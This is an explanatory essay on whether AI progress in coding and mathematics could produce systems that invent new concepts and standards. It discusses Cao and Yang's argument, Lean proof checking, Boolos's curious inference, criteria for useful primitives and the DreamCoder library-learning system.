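# Can AI progress on coding and mathematics lead to systems that revise their own concepts and standards?

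## The question and the systems it concerns

Proving a stated theorem and inventing the concept of a negative number are different kinds of mathematical work. Someone who sets out to prove that there are infinitely many primes already has a definition of "prime", rules for drawing conclusions and a way to tell when the proof is finished. But someone who knows only the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on has no number that solves x + 5 = 3. To solve it, they have to introduce numbers below zero and define how to add and multiply them. They also have to decide whether to accept these new numbers into mathematics, because they don't meet the old standard that numbers count things.

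AI systems have become very good at proving stated theorems and writing code that passes given tests. Researchers disagree about whether further progress will lead to systems that can revise their own concepts and standards, as mathematicians did when they introduced negative numbers. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, make the fullest case for doubt. They use the term *representational frame* for the concepts a system works with, the solutions it may search and the criteria that decide success. A *primitive* is a concept, operation or definition that serves as a single unit in building solutions. Looking for a proof of a given theorem is search within a frame, while adding the negative numbers is a frame change because it changes the space to be searched.

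### How language models learn

The systems are large language models, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training starts with a huge store of human writing. At each position, the training program calculates a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Using natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To produce text, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

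This is next-token prediction. A model can learn a good deal of mathematics this way, since the next line of a correct proof is easier to predict if the model has learned why it follows. But the penalty depends only on how well its predictions match existing text. Cao and Yang point out that such training rewards a new abstraction indirectly, when it happens to improve prediction.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the model according to the results of its own attempts. In a simple version, the model writes sixteen answers to one problem, and a *verifier* gives each answer a 1 if it passes or a 0 if it fails. A verifier is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate solution. If four answers pass, the training program makes the token sequences in those four more probable and those in the other twelve less probable. If all sixteen fail, the scores are equal and the problem provides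 no basis for adjusting the model. The developers have to supply problems and a verifier, but nobody has to write the solutions.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is a large-scale example of this method. According to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), the developers turned about 80 million mathematical statements into code that a computer can check, then trained the system on them by reinforcement learning, much like DeepMind's Go program AlphaZero. When given a hard problem, AlphaProof also generated millions of similar ones and learned from those before returning to the original. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, DeepMind's geometry system, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal standard.

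### Unit tests and proof assistants

In programming, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests. A unit test runs one small part of a program on an input for which the tester knows the right output, and checks that the program returns it. For a function that sorts lists, a test might supply 3, 1, 2 and require 1, 2, 3. The test takes a fraction of a second, but it covers only the case the tester wrote, so a function that always returned 1, 2, 3 would pass. Unit tests also can't check many aspects of a program. In *Solving maths won’t solve intelligence*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski notes that a statistical model can run and give the expected outputs even when its assumptions are indefensible.

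Mathematicians have a stricter checker called a proof assistant, a program that examines a proof line by line. The most relevant one here is Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to check that software works as intended. Lean is a programming language in which a user writes definitions, a statement and a proof. One layer of software expands the user's shorthand into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel then checks every step against fixed axioms and rules. Suppose a user wants to prove by induction that a + b = b + a for all whole numbers from zero up. The proof must cover b = 0 and then the step from each b to b + 1. If the user forgets the case b = 0, the kernel rejects the proof, even if that case looks obvious to a human reader.

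Unlike a language model, the kernel uses no probabilities and applies its rules literally, so a proof that passes is as reliable as the kernel, whatever produced it. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times reports, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Proof writers can also build on Mathlib, a shared library that, according to Lean's website, holds over a million lines of formal mathematics in algebra, analysis, topology and other fields.

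The kernel checks whether the conclusion follows. It cannot check whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians had in mind, or whether a definition was worth making, so people still decide those things.

Reinforcement learning needs an enormous number of verdicts on a system's attempts. Coding and mathematics suit it well because a test suite or a proof assistant's kernel can check attempts automatically, at little cost, as often as developers like. Testing a drug candidate may take years of clinical trials. There may be no agreed test at all for choosing a new research direction, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives this as an example of work where reinforcement learning is hard to apply.

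Progress has been rapid. In November 2025, OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős fell apart because the model had found overlooked solutions on the internet, according to Spektrum's *KI-Beweis*. In October 2026, OpenAI released 706 mathematical results at once, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by how long human testers need for a task. On its original plot, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months, or grew eightfold in a year, Newsroom America reported on 20 November 2026.

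Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that such curves are a good guide to ordinary work. He argues that mechanically scored tests select for clear-cut tasks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models handling much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply.

### The argument

The case against expecting frame change from this kind of progress has four steps.

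1. Current successes in coding and mathematics come from search within a frame that people supplied.
2. Open-ended intelligence, the capacity to keep producing useful novelty without a fixed set of problems, requires new primitives and revised standards of success.
3. Better search within a frame does not by itself provide these.
4. So open-ended intelligence needs a different kind of system.

Step 1 could be checked case by case. Cao and Yang observe that the makers of a benchmark fix the task, the permitted form of an answer and the standard of success before any model sees it, and that a theorem prover comes with its formal language and checker. The Riemann proof fits this description in one respect, because the statement Alpöge proved was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, according to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But Lean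 lets an author introduce new definitions on the way to a proof, so a proof may contain new concepts even when the language and checker are fixed. Finding out whether it does requires examining the proof itself.

Step 2 rests on history and partly on definition. As evidence, Cao and Yang list concepts, including number, entropy, gene and algorithm, that changed what people could describe and measure. Few would dispute the list, but it is less clear that *every* system capable of endless useful novelty must change what it can describe and measure. Cao and Yang also report a definition by Edward Hughes and colleagues under which a system is open-ended if an observer keeps finding its output both novel and learnable. That definition doesn't mention the system's internal concepts. They also report an account by Ida Momennejad and Roberta Raileanu in which open-endedness means combining primitives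 without end. On either view, a person could accept that human science advanced by changing its frames and still deny that open-ended intelligence requires such changes.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Cao and Yang say that larger models, more data, more computation per answer, longer context and better tools for agents all improve a system's search. They claim only that such techniques do not "necessarily" narrow the distance to open-endedness, which is more cautious than the summary in step 3. They name two obstacles, a *vocabulary gap* (inventing and keeping new primitives) and a *verifier gap* (judging a primitive whose value will show only in later use). If more search closes either gap as a side effect, step 3 is false, and a conceptual argument cannot rule that out. Cao and Yang describe their framework as mainly diagnostic and say it needs controlled experiments.

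How much step 4 requires depends on what counts as a different kind of system. Cao and Yang want training that rewards useful changes of representation, data that show how people arrived at a concept, a lasting store for invented primitives, and evaluation procedures that grow with the concepts. They would add these to next-token prediction rather than replace it. A language model with a new training objective and a permanent memory might satisfy them. The claim that language models are the wrong foundation altogether would need a further argument.

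### Three readings of "lead to"

The question of whether progress on coding and mathematics will *lead to* systems that revise their own concepts and standards can be read in at least three ways, and the argument is much more relevant to some of them than to others.

On one reading of the question, the same systems gain the ability to revise their own concepts and standards as they improve. A model trained on increasingly hard theorems would at some point start to invent definitions, because definitions help, and would learn to keep the good ones. This possibility contradicts step 3.

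Another reading of the question is whether skill acquired where answers are easy to check transfers to fields where they are not. In METR's latest round of tests, its researchers asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR employees judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results count against easy transfer to tasks that call for judgment. They are weaker evidence about frame change, since one can design a good evaluation out of existing concepts. A system might also change frames without this kind of transfer, for example by inventing concepts in number theory while remaining useless in a hospital.

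The last reading, succession, is that systems good at coding and mathematics could help people build a different system that has the missing ability. From August to October 2026, METR worked inside Anthropic to examine how fast the company's models were improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR concluded that by October they were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's own research. Both numbers are uncertain. They rely on an index of easily verified tasks, which may exaggerate the improvement, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The staff told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants.

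However, an assistant may be enough for succession. If researchers set out to build the kind of system that step 4 calls for, they will have to write and test a lot of code, and current models can help with that. So even if all four steps are true, progress in coding could still lead to frame-changing systems through a successor.

### Who takes which side

People on opposite sides of this dispute often read the question differently. Cao and Yang address the first reading and deny that improvement along present lines is enough to produce such systems. They consider Tom Zahavy a like-minded critic. In *LLMs Can't Jump* (2026), he argues that language models struggle with leaps like the one from Newton's mechanics to general relativity.

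Kucharski doubts that skill in mathematics will transfer to other kinds of reasoning. He wrote soon after an OpenAI model had disproved an Erdős conjecture about points in the plane, and he was responding to start-ups that, as he describes them, claim machines that master mathematical reasoning can master intelligence. His counterexamples come from law and politics. The Prussian legal code of 1794 had more than 17,000 articles and was supposed to cover every possible situation, but it left its technical terms undefined, so judges had to rely on their own interpretation. He argues that people must choose what is fair or equal and cannot settle it by proof. Understanding AI treats the question as unsettled and allows that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

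On the other side, Axiom Math, a start-up valued at $1.6 billion, is betting that progress in mathematics will transfer to other fields. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, describes its plan to build a verified mathematical foundation on which AI agents can write software and eventually do science. According to Understanding AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, took the Riemann proof as the alarm signal that people had named in advance. Tim Genewein and colleagues (2026) raise the most direct objection to step 3. As Cao and Yang summarise it, if intelligence is a form of search, then a suitable open-ended search process will yield steadily stronger general performance. Cao and Yang call this view complementary to their own, but whether it is depends on what "suitable" means, because a search process that can add to its own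 primitives already does part of what they say is missing.

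## What a representational frame is

Whether a search can add to its own primitives depends on what counts as part of the frame and what counts as part of the search. Even a school exercise that asks for a number whose square is 49 has a frame. Its concepts are number and multiplication, its candidate solutions are the numbers the pupils have learned about, and an answer succeeds if its square is 49. Pupils who know only zero and the positive numbers will find only 7. Once they have learned about negative numbers, the same question has a second answer, −7.

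### Levels at which a frame is fixed

It is easy to list what the pupils know, but harder to do the same for a language model that writes Lean proofs, because at least six things could count as the model's concepts or limits, and they change at different times.

| Level | What it is | Who or what changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Token set | The pieces of text the model reads and writes | Developers, before training |
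| Weights | The adjustable numbers inside the model | The training program |
| Learned features | Internal patterns that respond to some property of the text | Training, by changing the weights |
| Formal language | The grammar and rules of Lean or Python | The developers of the language |
| Stock of definitions | The concepts and functions already written in that language | Anyone who writes a definition, including the model |
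| Problem statement | The question and the test of success | Whoever sets the problem |

A fixed token set is a very weak limit on new concepts, because tokens combine freely. In 1865, the physicist Rudolf Clausius coined the word "entropy" for a new quantity, using existing letters. Cao and Yang allow for this in a footnote, remarking that a new concept may be just a new stable meaning for an old symbol.

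As a model reads a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers. A feature is a pattern in such a list that grows strong when the text has some property, such as being in French. A model's weights start out random, so its useful features come from training. Some features work like reusable tools. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) describes an experiment by Lippl and colleagues, who isolated a model's internal patterns for operations such as finding the nearest city when planning a route. When they added one of these patterns while the model worked on an unrelated task, such as a competition mathematics problem, its response reliably showed the same operation.

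Ordinary use after training doesn't change a model's weights, so a released model approaches each new problem with the features it already has. The formal language is also fixed, in that a user can't change the rules by which Lean's kernel checks a proof. (A user can add an axiom, but Lean will list it among the assumptions of any proof that relies on it.) But a model can freely add definitions, writing one at the top of a file and using it in the next line.

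So current systems work within a fixed frame in the sense that their tokens are fixed, as are their weights once training ends. But their features change during training, and a model that writes Lean isn't limited to a fixed set of definitions.

### Does next-token prediction change representations?

Cao and Yang claim that next-token prediction involves "no representation frame change". They write a step of thinking as Rₜ₊₁ = T(Rₜ), where Rₜ is the system's representation at time t and T is an operation on it. For next-token prediction, they take R to be the model's representation of the preceding text and T to be the identity operation, which leaves R unchanged.

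This holds for the token set and the penalty formula, which stay the same throughout training, but not for features. After a round of training, a model computes different internal numbers for the same sentence, and over trillions of tokens it acquires features that it did not have at the start, so T is not the identity at the level of features.

Elsewhere Cao and Yang concede that models form concepts, but they say these are inherited from the training data and not initiated by the model. That is fair for a model that learned "eigenvalue" from textbooks, but it fits reinforcement learning less well. AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself without records of human games, so it can't have inherited its features from human players, although people supplied the rules and the definition of winning.

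A narrower version of the claim holds. Features stop forming when training ends, and an abstraction that a released model invents while working on a problem is lost when the context ends, as Cao and Yang point out. A new definition can be saved in a file, but keeping a new feature requires further training.

### Definitions that can be expanded away

General languages pose a more serious difficulty for the notion of a frame, because they can already express so much. A Python program can calculate anything that any computer can, given enough time and memory, and mathematicians can state most of present-day mathematics in Lean. Every concept that a system writing in these languages might "invent" is therefore already among the texts it could write. On this view, inventing a concept is just finding a particular string, and there is no difference between changing a frame and searching within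 one.

Logic seems to support this. Suppose we define "n is prime" as "n is greater than 1, and whenever n = a × b, either a or b is 1". We can then replace "prime" with the longer phrase wherever it occurs. "There are infinitely many primes" becomes a longer sentence about multiplication that is true in exactly the same circumstances. Logicians call this kind of definition explicit. Adding one is *conservative*, which means that it doesn't let us prove any statement in the old vocabulary that we couldn't prove before. Lean's kernel treats ordinary definitions this way and can replace a defined name with its meaning whenever a check requires it. Lean users can also declare new types by listing how to build their elements, but the kernel accepts these only under fixed rules.

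Even a new logic can be a set of definitions inside an existing one. In *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026) teach many logics inside higher-order logic, in which variables can stand for properties and functions as well as objects. They add modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, in a handful of lines. They treat a statement as something that can be true in some possible worlds and false in others, and define "necessarily A" to mean that A is true in every world accessible from the present one.

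Their course also includes a case in which the available concepts failed. It consists of four sentences: "Jones ought to go and help his neighbours." "It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming." "If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them." "He doesn't go." The sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. But in a logic with one operator for "it ought to be that", each of the four textbook translations either makes the sentences contradict one another or makes one of them follow from the others. Logicians responded with a new operator for an obligation that holds *given* some condition. In the system that Benzmüller and colleagues use, this operator is another set of definitions. The host language could express the concept before anyone thought of it, but somebody still had to notice that the old operator was inadequate and propose a new one.

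### Boolos's curious inference

Even if a definition adds nothing to what a language can express, it can make the difference between finding a proof and never finding it, because expressions can become much longer when defined terms are written out in full. If each of thirty definitions uses the previous one twice, writing out the last one in full takes 2³⁰, or about a billion, copies of the starting expression.

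The logician George Boolos gave a much more extreme example of how the choice of concepts affects length in *A Curious Inference* (1987). Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, sets out its five premises, which hold for all n and x:

1. f(n, 1) = s1
2. f(1, sx) = ssf(1, x)
3. f(sn, sx) = f(n, f(sn, x))
4. D(1)
5. If D(x), then D(sx)

The conclusion is D(f(ssss1, ssss1)). Here s means "the number after", so s1 is 2 and ssss1 is 5, and the conclusion is that f(5, 5) has the property D. All we know about D from the premises is that 1 has it and that if a number has it, so does the next.

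The function f grows very fast. The premises imply that f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, and f(3, x) is a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. So f(3, 4) is 65,536. The value of f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger still.

In first-order logic, variables stand only for objects, which here are numbers. The obvious first-order proof starts with D(1) and applies premise 5 repeatedly to get D(2), D(3), and so on until it reaches f(5, 5). Boolos estimated, as Ketland reports, that even the shortest derivation in a standard first-order system needs at least f(4, 4) symbols, vastly more than the number of atoms in the universe.

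Second-order logic also has variables for properties, which make the proof short. A property is *inductive* if 1 has it and sx has it whenever x does. Let N be the property of having every inductive property. It follows that N is itself inductive. The proof then runs as follows.

1. By premises 4 and 5, D is inductive, so everything with N has D. It is enough to show that f(5, 5) has N.
2. Call n *good* if f(n, x) has N for every x that has N. The number 1 is good, because f(1, 1) = s1, which has N, and if f(1, x) has N then so does f(1, sx), which is ssf(1, x).
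3. If n is good, so is sn. For f(sn, 1) = s1, which has N. And if f(sn, x) has N, then so does f(sn, sx), because it equals f(n, f(sn, x)) and n is good.
4. Therefore 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are all good. Since 5 has N, f(5, 5) has N, and so it has D.

The argument works without calculating f(5, 5) because it uses comprehension, the principle that any condition one can write down determines a property. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL has checked a fourteen-lemma version of the proof, published as *Boolos Curious Inference*.

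Ketland notes that the second-order proof fills less than a page even without abbreviations. The saving comes from variables for properties, which first-order logic lacks, not from abbreviating long phrases. This complicates the proof's use as a reply, because a defender of the objection can answer that Lean already has such variables, so the short proof was in Lean's space from the beginning.

Experiments with automated provers, programs that search for proofs on their own, address that answer. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) gave Boolos's problem to provers for higher-order logic, which can express the short proof. The provers could not solve it unaided. The researchers then supplied definitions of "inductive" and of "f(x, y) has every inductive property". With these, three of the five provers tested found a proof within the 300-second limit,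 and the fastest, E, took 13.8 seconds. When the researchers merged the two definitions into one, E took 0.3 seconds, but the other four failed. The successful provers found the intermediate lemmas without help.

These programs lacked a concept, even though their language was sufficient. Benzmüller and colleagues attribute this to the way people build provers. A proof that establishes a lemma and then uses it contains what logicians call a cut. Automated provers mostly avoid cuts, because a prover that allowed them freely would have to consider every conceivable lemma. Avoiding cuts keeps the search manageable but also excludes some short proofs from it. Benzmüller and colleagues reported in 2026 that a person still has to supply one definition.

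Conventional provers do not learn from text, so their failure is poor evidence about language models. A language model might well write down the right definition, but Boolos's article and several later ones contain it, so the model would have taken the concept from them rather than formed it itself. The 2022 experiments also give some support to the view that search can produce new concepts. Benzmüller and colleagues suggest that whenever a problem contains a function defined step by step, a prover could introduce the matching inductive property and try it. A prover that did this successfully would be searching over definitions as well as proofs.

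New vocabulary can shorten proofs even when it is conservative. Ketland mentions a second-order extension of ordinary arithmetic that proves no new arithmetical statements but makes some proofs vastly shorter. His more everyday example uses the concept of number, which is on Cao and Yang's list. If a hundred people each live in exactly one of 99 houses, at least two of them share a house. With numbers and functions, the proof takes a few lines. Without them, "there are a hundred people" becomes a very long sentence with a separate variable for each person, and Ketland thinks the shortest proof would probably exceed 10⁸ symbols.

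It therefore makes more sense to describe a frame by what a system can find with the time and memory it has than by what its language can express. Cao and Yang's numerical test for a new primitive does this by counting only the solutions within a search budget. The drawback is that a faster computer also brings longer solutions within reach, without any conceptual advance. In Boolos's case, a conceptual advance is easy to distinguish from faster hardware because no computer could ever write out the first-order proof. With shorter proofs, whether a new definition was necessary or merely convenient may depend on the hardware.

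### Combining, exploring and transforming

In *Creativity and Artificial Intelligence* (1998), the philosopher Margaret Boden draws a related distinction between three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does. Exploratory creativity works out the possibilities of an existing style or system of rules, which she calls a conceptual space. Proving a new theorem in Euclid's geometry would be an example. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Geometers did this when they gave up Euclid's assumption that exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point not on it.

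Frame change is close to Boden's transformational creativity, while combination and exploration can both happen within a frame. But Boden accepts that there is no sharp line between exploration and transformation. People who explore a space also adjust its minor rules, and deciding when an adjustment is deep enough to count as a transformation is partly a matter of judgment. Describing transformation as making "impossible" ideas possible also faces the expressibility objection, because hardly any mathematical idea is impossible in a space as large as Lean's.

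She also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to everyone. A feature for "eigenvalue" that forms during training is new to the model but not to mathematics. The new primitives that open-ended intelligence requires, according to step 2 of the argument, would have to be new to mathematics as well.

Momennejad and Raileanu define open-endedness in terms of combination. They start with a finite set of primitives P and a set C of ways to combine them, such as doing one operation after another, repeating an operation or choosing between two. The *closure* L(P, C) is everything a system can reach by repeatedly applying C to P. For example, the closure of 0 under "add one" is the set of natural numbers, so one primitive and one rule are enough to generate an infinite set. They call a system open-ended if it can search the closure of a minimal P and C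 and generate an unbounded range of algorithms, representations and solutions across different worlds.

An infinite closure is easy to produce. A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on forever has an unbounded output, but it isn't intelligent. Momennejad and Raileanu accept that size alone is not the criterion. They want the smallest P and C whose closure covers the relevant tasks, and they propose training models to predict the next primitive instead of the next token.

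Cao and Yang object that composition requires primitives that already exist, and in their view inventing those primitives is the hard part.

### What counts as a primitive

How deep this disagreement goes depends on what one calls a primitive. Momennejad and Raileanu do let the set P grow. If the sequence "calculate a distance, compare it with a threshold, choose a branch" turns up in 90% of navigation tasks, their system would wrap it up as a single unit and add it to the stock, much as a programmer turns a recurring block of code into a function. Call the new unit m. Since m was already a combination of old primitives, it belonged to the closure before, and adding it changes nothing:

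L(P ∪ {m}, C) = L(P, C)

So m isn't new when measured by what is reachable in principle. Momennejad and Raileanu also describe agents that expand their closure by discovering primitives, but such a primitive can't be a combination of old ones. Their formal definitions contain no operation that would produce one, and they leave its discovery to training.

If we measure what can be reached within a budget, m may be very important, because a solution that took a hundred steps might now take forty. Cao and Yang use the same measure to test a primitive, so by their standard, wrapping up a useful sequence can add to the vocabulary. The two pairs of researchers agree more on this point than the word "composition" suggests, though they still disagree about where the initial units come from.

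Eigenvalues, which Cao and Yang list among inventions that changed mathematical vocabulary, are a clear example of a concept that we can define completely in old terms. A matrix is a table of numbers that acts on lists of numbers, called vectors. The matrix A with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns (x, y) into (2x + y, x + 2y). Most vectors change direction under A, but A multiplies (1, 1) by 3, giving (3, 3), and multiplies (1, −1) by 1, leaving it unchanged. These multipliers, 3 and 1, are the eigenvalues of A. In general, λ is an eigenvalue of a matrix A if Av = λv for some vector v other than zero.

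That definition uses only multiplication and equality, so if these are among the primitives, "eigenvalue" lies in the closure and anyone can replace it with its definition. The concept is still very useful. Applying A to (1, 0) a hundred times directly takes a hundred matrix multiplications. Instead, one can write (1, 0) as half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), multiply the first term by 3¹⁰⁰, leave the second unchanged, and add them. The same method works for any number of repetitions and for many other matrices.

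Whether the closure includes negative numbers depends on what P and C contain. Suppose P has only the natural numbers and addition. Adding natural numbers always gives a natural number, so −2 is outside the closure, and no amount of searching will solve x + 5 = 3. Now suppose C can also form pairs and treat different pairs as the same object when they meet some condition. The pair (a, b) can then stand for a − b, with (a, b) and (c, d) counted as the same number when a + d = b + c. This makes (0, 2) represent −2. Pairs are added part by part, so (0, 2) + (5, 0) = (5, 2), which is the same number as (3, 0), or 3. The equation therefore has the solution (0, 2), which is made entirely from natural numbers.

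So negative numbers are a new primitive relative to the smaller set of tools and a combination relative to the larger one. But mathematicians had calculated with negative numbers for many centuries before anyone constructed them from pairs, so we can learn little from their place in the closure about how people found them.

Definable concepts can also give mathematicians a reason to make more radical extensions. The matrix that turns (x, y) into (−y, x) rotates the plane by a quarter-turn. It leaves no line through the origin in place, so it has no real eigenvalue. An eigenvalue would have to satisfy λ² = −1, so mathematicians who want this matrix to have one must extend the numbers again.

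If a primitive counts as new only when nobody could define it from the existing ones, step 2 is hard to believe. Mathematicians can define nearly all of their concepts from the last hundred years in set theory, so by this test they would hardly have changed frames in that time. Step 2 is more plausible if a primitive counts as new whenever it makes it possible to find solutions that were out of reach. But then step 3, the claim that better search does not by itself supply new primitives, is harder to defend, because a system that writes definitions and keeps the useful ones might supply them through search.

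The two examples also differ in the third part of the frame, the criteria of success. Mathematicians could adopt eigenvalues without changing their idea of a number or of a correct proof, but to accept −2 they had to change their idea of a number. Constructing −2 from pairs of natural numbers does not settle whether they should make that change.

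## Inventing new concepts

A program can easily make up definitions. Ten symbols give 10,000 sequences of length four, and a program could name each one, but most of the names would be useless. Closing the vocabulary gap therefore mainly requires finding useful definitions and keeping them for later.

Cao and Yang use the principle of minimum description length to tell useful primitives from useless ones. On this principle, a concept is good if it shortens the total description of many things, even after we add the length of its own definition. "Number" is worth having because it applies to any collection of objects, including collections nobody has seen yet.

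### Two conditions for a useful primitive

Suppose that a system writes its solutions as strings of symbols, and that we add a new primitive called π (here just a label, unrelated to circles). In slightly simplified notation:

- F is a family of tasks, and f is any task in it.
- B is the search budget, the number of candidate solutions the system can try for each task.
- c(π) is the number of symbols needed to define π in the old language.
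- S(f) is the length of the shortest solution to f that the system can find within budget B in the old language. If it can't find one, S(f) = ∞.
- S′(f) is the same length once π is part of the language.

Cao and Yang call π *generative* for F and B if it meets two conditions, where Σ means adding up over all the tasks in F:

1. *Amortised compression*: c(π) + Σ S′(f) < Σ S(f). The primitive saves more symbols across the family than its definition costs.
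2. *Feasibility extension*: for at least one task, S(f) = ∞ but S′(f) is finite. The primitive brings something within reach that was out of reach before.

For example, if a language has 10 symbols and the budget is 10⁹ candidates, the system can try all of the roughly 111 million programs of up to 8 symbols. Including programs of 9 symbols would bring the total to about 1.1 billion, which is over the budget.

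The solutions to Tasks 1, 2 and 3 are each 8 symbols long and share a 4-symbol fragment. The solution to Task 4 is 14 symbols long and uses that fragment three times. There are 10¹⁴ programs of that length, 100,000 times as many as the system's budget allows, so it can't realistically find the solution by trying them in order.

Now we give the fragment a one-symbol name, which takes 4 symbols to define. Using the name replaces 4 symbols with 1 in each of the first three solutions, and 12 symbols with 3 in the solution to task 4.

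| Task | Shortest solution before | Found within budget? | Shortest solution after | Found within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 8 each | Yes | 5 each | Yes |
| 4 | 14 | No | 5 | Yes |

For the first three tasks, the total falls from 24 symbols to 15, or 19 with the definition. Task 4 is now easy, because even with 11 symbols to choose from, there are only about 177,000 programs of up to 5 symbols. But if task 1 were the only task, the definition would raise the total from 8 symbols to 9 (5 + 4), so it takes at least two such tasks to make the definition worthwhile.

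A name also enlarges every search, because there is one more symbol to try at each position. If we added four names instead of one, the language would have 14 symbols and about 1.6 billion programs of up to 8 symbols. The system could then no longer solve an 8-symbol task that used none of the named fragments.

### What goes wrong when a task stays unsolved

In the example, the totals of 24 and 19 leave out task 4. Cao and Yang's formula includes every task in F, and the length for an unsolved task is infinite. With task 4 included, the total before naming the fragment is 8 + 8 + 8 + ∞ = ∞, so any finite total afterwards is smaller. Even a primitive with a definition a million symbols long would pass the compression test, as long as it made task 4 solvable and kept the other three solvable.

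A useful fragment can also fail the test. Suppose we add a fifth task that needs 40 symbols and doesn't contain the fragment. Both totals are now infinite, and ∞ < ∞ is false, so the fragment fails even though it is just as useful as before.

Read literally, the two conditions together require only that some task in F was out of reach before the concept was introduced and that every task in F is within reach afterwards. They do not require compression. If F were a realistic family, such as all the open problems in number theory, hardly any concept would meet both conditions.

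The simplest fix is to add up lengths only for the tasks the system could solve beforehand. The fragment then passes, with a total of 19 against 24, whether or not the fifth task is in the family, and the million-symbol primitive fails. But a concept that helps only with previously unsolvable tasks also fails, because it has no old solutions to shorten. We could instead accept any primitive that makes a new task solvable, but then we would have to accept the whole 14-symbol solution to task 4 as a "concept" with a one-symbol name.

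Neither version of the test counts the work of *finding* π. A system with only task 4 would have to guess the fragment. If it also has the other three tasks, it can solve them first, compare the solutions and notice what they share.

### DreamCoder

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) describe DreamCoder as a system that learns to write programs by automatically building up its own library of functions. It starts with a few basic functions and typically 100 to 200 training tasks. For example, it might have to find a program that turns several lists of numbers into sorted versions, given both the original and sorted lists. It then repeats a cycle of three phases.

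1. *Wake.* The system searches for programs that solve the tasks. A neural network looks at each task and estimates which functions the solution is likely to use, and the system tries the most probable programs first. It keeps up to five solutions per task.
2. *Abstraction.* The system looks for parts that its solutions have in common. It adds a part to the library as a new function if this reduces the combined length of the library and the rewritten solutions, and continues until no addition helps.
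3. *Dreaming.* The system trains the neural network. Half of the training examples are tasks it solved while awake. For the other half, it assembles random programs from the library, runs them to produce new tasks, and solves those.

The abstraction phase applies a rule much like amortised compression. It already includes the repair, because it counts only programs that the system found during its wake phase.

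Finding common parts is hard because two programs can do similar things without looking alike. Ellis and colleagues give the example of one program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts one from every number. Written out in basic operations, the two have no obvious function in common. But the system can rewrite both in equivalent forms that share `map`, a function that applies an operation to each item in a list. There are about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite these programs, and DreamCoder can consider them all in minutes because it stores each shared part just once.

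Ellis and colleagues explain in a footnote that the difficulty of a search is roughly its breadth (the number of plausible functions at each step) raised to the power of its depth (the length of the program). New library functions reduce depth but increase breadth. The neural network reduces breadth again by ruling out functions that are unlikely to help with the task.

In the list-processing experiment, DreamCoder built about 20 new functions from 109 training tasks. It first learned to filter a list, then used that function to build one that finds the largest element, and used that in turn to build one that finds the nth largest. It could then sort a list by taking the largest element, the second largest and so on. This sorting program makes five function calls, but would need 32 if written in the original functions. DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes, while Ellis and colleagues estimate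 that finding the 32-call version by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years.

The system trained on 128 text-editing tasks, such as turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.", and was then tested on 108 problems from a 2017 competition. With ten minutes for each problem, it solved 3.7% before training and 79.6% afterwards. On drawing and tower-building tasks, it eventually solved nearly all the test problems, while versions without abstraction or without dreaming solved no more than 60%.

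In two further experiments, DreamCoder started with less built-in knowledge. In the first, it had basic arithmetic and functions for handling lists, and had to find 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical data. After eight cycles, it had found 93% of them. Along the way, it built vector sums, inner products, and a general pattern for inverse-square laws that it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. In the second, it had a few primitives from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp, and had to solve 20 introductory programming exercises. After about five days on 64 processors, it had solved them all and reinvented many of the standard tools of modern functional programming.

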